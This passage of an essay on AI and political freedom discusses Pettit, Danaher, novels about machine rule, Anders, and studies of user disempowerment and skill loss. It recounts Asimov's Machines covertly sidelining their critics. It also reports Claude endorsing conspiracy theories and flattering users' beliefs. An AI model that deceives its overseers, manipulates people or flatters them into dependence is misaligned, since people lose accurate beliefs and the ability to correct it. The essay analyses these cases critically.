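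Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate people, so a flood limits what they can do but does not dominate them. Since Lem's regulators have no desires, we might class them with floods, although this would be harder to do with AI agents that make plans and pursue goals. But somebody sets the regulator's goals and maintains it. If a company can change its advice overnight, and people follow that advice without thinking, the company has the kind of power that worried Wiener more than the machine itself did.

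Two countries could take the same advice from the same program under very different conditions. In one, parliament has published the program's goals, courts hear complaints about it, and a rival program is ready to replace it. In the other, a single company supplies the program and nobody can inspect it. The citizens of both countries may be equally rich and face equally little interference, but only those of the second depend on a company's goodwill. Pettit's account captures this difference, which a comparison of results would miss.

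Giving a machine only an advisory role therefore protects freedom less than it seems to. People may be freer under a machine that decides alone, within limits they can change, than under one whose advice is too risky to ignore. Pettit's standard also allows a good deal of delegation. He favours keeping some decisions out of elected politicians' direct control, as many countries do with interest rates, provided that citizens can contest them.

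### Decisions nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of government even if the decisions are excellent. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms, with or without human supervisors, structure and constrain the ways people can take part in decisions. In his view, a legitimate public procedure must let people participate in it and understand it, and growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.

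Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. Older warehouses kept books with books and furniture with furniture, so any worker could learn the system. Amazon's program puts each item wherever there is space, which wastes less room, but workers can't find anything unless the program plots their route. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it works. Danaher fears that public decisions could become just as hard to follow, through a series of steps that each bring a real improvement.

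He does not think it is enough for people to know that a tax program picks out likely evaders. If a state is going to use force against people, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors it relies on, though not every detail. Trade secrecy often prevents this, as do programs that form their own rules from data. New programs also run on top of older ones, so even an expert would need a long time to work out how the whole system operates.

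Danaher nevertheless opposes simply dismantling these systems. They can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed office would miss, and careful designers may be able to make them less biased than officials. He looks for ways to keep people involved, but doubts that any of them would be enough alone. Human review would give power to the few experts able to do it. Giving every citizen a personal AI assistant might make matters worse. When people and computers played chess in teams, the strongest human players were often at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer.

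One defence of algocracy is that people already defer to things they don't understand. Hardly anyone has read all the laws they live under, and few shoppers could say why bread costs what it does. If legitimacy required every citizen to understand every procedure, no modern state would be legitimate. Danaher replies that deference to experts is a compromise we should overcome if we can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. He thereby concedes that existing governments fail his test too, so his reply doesn't explain why relying on machines would make a government illegitimate when relying on tax lawyers does not.

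*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that a patient can reasonably follow a medical program that nobody understands, because trials have measured its accuracy, the patient has grounds for trust, and patient and doctor want the same thing. These features are often missing, it argues, when computers exercise power over people. It adds that showing that a decision is right doesn't show that the right body made it, or made it properly. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) likewise holds that a good purpose isn't enough to justify power.

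By these standards, deference to experts and laws is a weaker precedent for machine regulation than it appears, because people can ask for a second opinion and a parliament can repeal an unpopular law. Markets are a closer precedent, because prices aren't set by officials whom voters can remove. But people have never simply accepted market outcomes, which is why there are minimum wages and rent controls. A machine regulator that took over from experts, laws and markets would remove the means people now use to correct each of them.

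*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* also disputes Danaher's argument. It claims that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. We therefore can't judge them simply by the standards for human rulers. But the agency that uses an algorithm does have duties. Australia's welfare department, for example, owed people a lawful calculation of their debts.

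### Five imagined societies

Novelists have imagined life under such arrangements in far more detail than philosophers have. Their stories are useful as thought experiments, provided we notice what each author has assumed, but they aren't evidence of what would happen, because the author decides how each one ends.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation when they press a button. They no longer know how to live without it, and nobody understands all of it. When the music develops faults and the bathwater begins to smell, they complain to a committee and then get used to it. Eventually the Machine stops and they die. Forster assumes a single Machine with no substitute and a population with almost no practical skills. A society could avoid this ending by running several independent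 systems and making sure some people keep those skills.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines plan the world economy, one for each region. They work perfectly, and officials carry out their recommendations. Then small economic problems appear, such as a surplus of steel and a delayed canal. The world's chief official suspects that opponents of the Machines are disobeying instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines allow for disobedience and are causing the problems themselves. They are quietly removing their opponents from their positions because they judge that humanity needs the Machines.

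Asimov's people stay prosperous, but they no longer know where they are going and can't effectively object. Calvin answers that humanity never had a say in its future and was always at the mercy of economic forces and war. This repeats the defence from existing deference, but economic forces don't single out their critics. Asimov assumes that the Machines can pursue only humanity's good and that they know what it is. On Pettit's account, people would be unfree even if both assumptions were true.

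Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) is about people who have lost their usefulness. Engineers have recorded the movements of skilled machinists on tape, and the tapes now run the factories. A computer decides how many of each product America needs. People whose test scores are too low for the professions can join the army or a public works corps. They have houses, appliances and security, and many of them are miserable. Rebels eventually smash the machines, but a crowd soon starts repairing one that sells orange drink. Vonnegut assumes that people's self-respect depends on doing work that others need, and that the society he imagines offers them no other source of it.

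Lem told a harsher story in the twenty-fourth voyage of Ijon Tichy, the space traveller of *The Star Diaries* (1957). On one planet, new machines have put the workers out of work. Goods pile up, but the workers can't afford them and starve, and the law protects the owners' freedom too strictly for anyone to interfere. The inhabitants build a machine to establish perfect order without violating anyone's liberty. It turns them into shiny discs and arranges the discs in attractive patterns.

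In Ashby's terms, the machine has solved its problem by reducing the variety of what it regulates, since discs cause no disturbances. The story depends on a machine that follows orders absurdly literally and on people who would rather build it than share the goods. A milder version needs neither assumption. Predictable citizens are easier for any regulator to manage, so it may gradually favour whatever makes people more alike, and they might come to like the result.

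Iain M. Banks imagined the most attractive arrangement in his novels about the Culture, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run the Culture's ships and artificial worlds. People live for centuries without money or compulsory work and spend their time as they please. They vote on some matters but have little political power compared with the Minds, and most don't miss it.

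The Minds are not always open with the Culture's citizens. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture's agents manoeuvre a bored champion game player into visiting a cruel empire, where he helps bring about its collapse without knowing the plan. Banks assumes that the Minds are fond of people, that the many Minds watch one another, and that anyone who dislikes the Culture can leave. The right to leave serves some of the purposes that elections serve elsewhere, but it too lasts only as long as the Minds respect it.

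Machines provide for both Vonnegut's Americans and Banks's citizens, and neither group has much influence. Their lives feel different mainly because Vonnegut's society still ranks people by jobs that it no longer has for them. If Vonnegut and Banks are right about human nature, some of the humiliation of having no job would come from customs that people could change.

### Shame before one's own products

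The German philosopher Günther Anders thought the humiliation went deeper. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), he recalls visiting a technical exhibition in California in 1942 with a friend, who fell silent in front of the machines and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that the friend was ashamed of his clumsy, old-fashioned hands. He called this feeling "Promethean shame", after the Titan who gave people fire. He thought we feel it when we compare ourselves with things we have made and wish we had been designed as carefully, rather than born.

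Anders repeated a story that the American authorities had taken a decision about the Korean War away from General Douglas MacArthur and given it to an "electric brain". The story is historically doubtful, since President Truman overruled MacArthur and dismissed him in 1951. Anders thought that people who preferred a machine's judgement in such a matter would be humiliating themselves, because they would have accepted calculation as the standard for judging a conscience.

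Even without painful lessons, shame of this kind could lead to the obedience that Lem describes. People who regard themselves as defective machines may defer to a program before checking whether it is better. But Anders built a large theory on one friend's gesture. People also often take pride in what they have made, and hardly anyone feels ashamed that a crane can lift more than they can.

Board games are a fairer test, because players had long treated skill at them as a sign of intelligence. The South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired three years later, he said even the best human player would face an opponent nobody could defeat. Other players reacted differently. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves professionals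 had made since 1950 and found that, after programs surpassed people, the professionals made better moves, as judged by a Go program, and tried more new ones. But Go players choose to keep playing, and nobody takes decisions away from them because a program would make better ones.

### How people use AI today

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic and two academic researchers, is the largest study of whether current AI users are giving up their own judgement. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study counts people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms, for example by looking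 for users who asked Claude to make their moral judgements or to write their personal messages word for word.

Claude models, rather than people, read the conversations. One model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". In a test, the stronger model's rating was within one step of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time.

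Claude might have seriously distorted a user's beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for instance by confirming a delusion. Users delegated moral judgements or personal decisions to a severe degree even less often. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

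A smaller number of conversations contained direct evidence of harm. Some users acted on conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed, and most of them expressed no regret. Others sent partners or relatives messages Claude had written, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs of false beliefs taking hold in about one conversation in 2,100, and of actions that went against a user's values in about one in 5,600. They consider these figures a lower limit, because most people who regret following Claude's advice probably don't return to say so.

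The figures could also be too high, because severe cases are so rare that a few false alarms would make a large difference. If the rating model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of reality, about two-thirds of the reported cases would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a user was becoming more dependent from month to month. Users of other companies' models may behave differently.

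Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose, especially from about June 2025. The reason is unclear. The mix of people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, except when they had acted on the advice and regretted it. This suggests that some people like handing over their judgement, at least at the time. It also gives companies a reason to be careful, because a model trained on such ratings might learn to encourage people to do this.

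Lem imagined a regulator that wins people's trust by being right when they disagree with it. Claude's influence in these cases was almost the reverse, since it most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with them too readily. People may therefore come to depend on an adviser no wiser than they are, and such an adviser wouldn't meet even the first of Raz's conditions.

Lem's prediction about a new mythology fits a small group of users, although he expected people to accuse the machines of greed, and these users credited Claude with wisdom or love. Some called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others treated it as a husband or girlfriend and insisted that the relationship was real. Users who deferred to Claude more often saw it as an expert or mentor. The count is unreliable because the rating model also flagged users who made Claude call *them* master.

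### Losing skills

Sharma and colleagues consider a lost skill disempowering only when people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where she wants if she has satellite navigation. The researchers did not measure whether users lose skills.

In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues tested how chatbots affected learning among nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 got practice marks 48 per cent higher than those of pupils with only books and notes, but scored 17 per cent lower than that group in a later exam without the chatbot. They did not seem to realize that they had learned less. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of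 answers, and did about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised without AI.

Adults can have the same problem. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the programmers with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Those who asked it to explain the code tended to score higher than those who simply let it write the code.

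Both experiments measured how well people learn something new over a short period, not whether they forget what they already know. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without their AI aid are closer to an example of forgetting, but nobody has followed a large group of people for years to see whether relying on AI weakens their judgement in general.

The skills in these studies also differ from navigation by the stars, because people need them to check the machine. A sailor can see whether she has reached the right harbour without knowing how the satellites work. But a pupil who hasn't learned algebra can't tell when the chatbot's algebra is wrong, and a programmer who scored badly in the quiz may miss errors in the assistant's code. Such people could still refuse a machine's advice, but they would have little basis for deciding when to refuse it.
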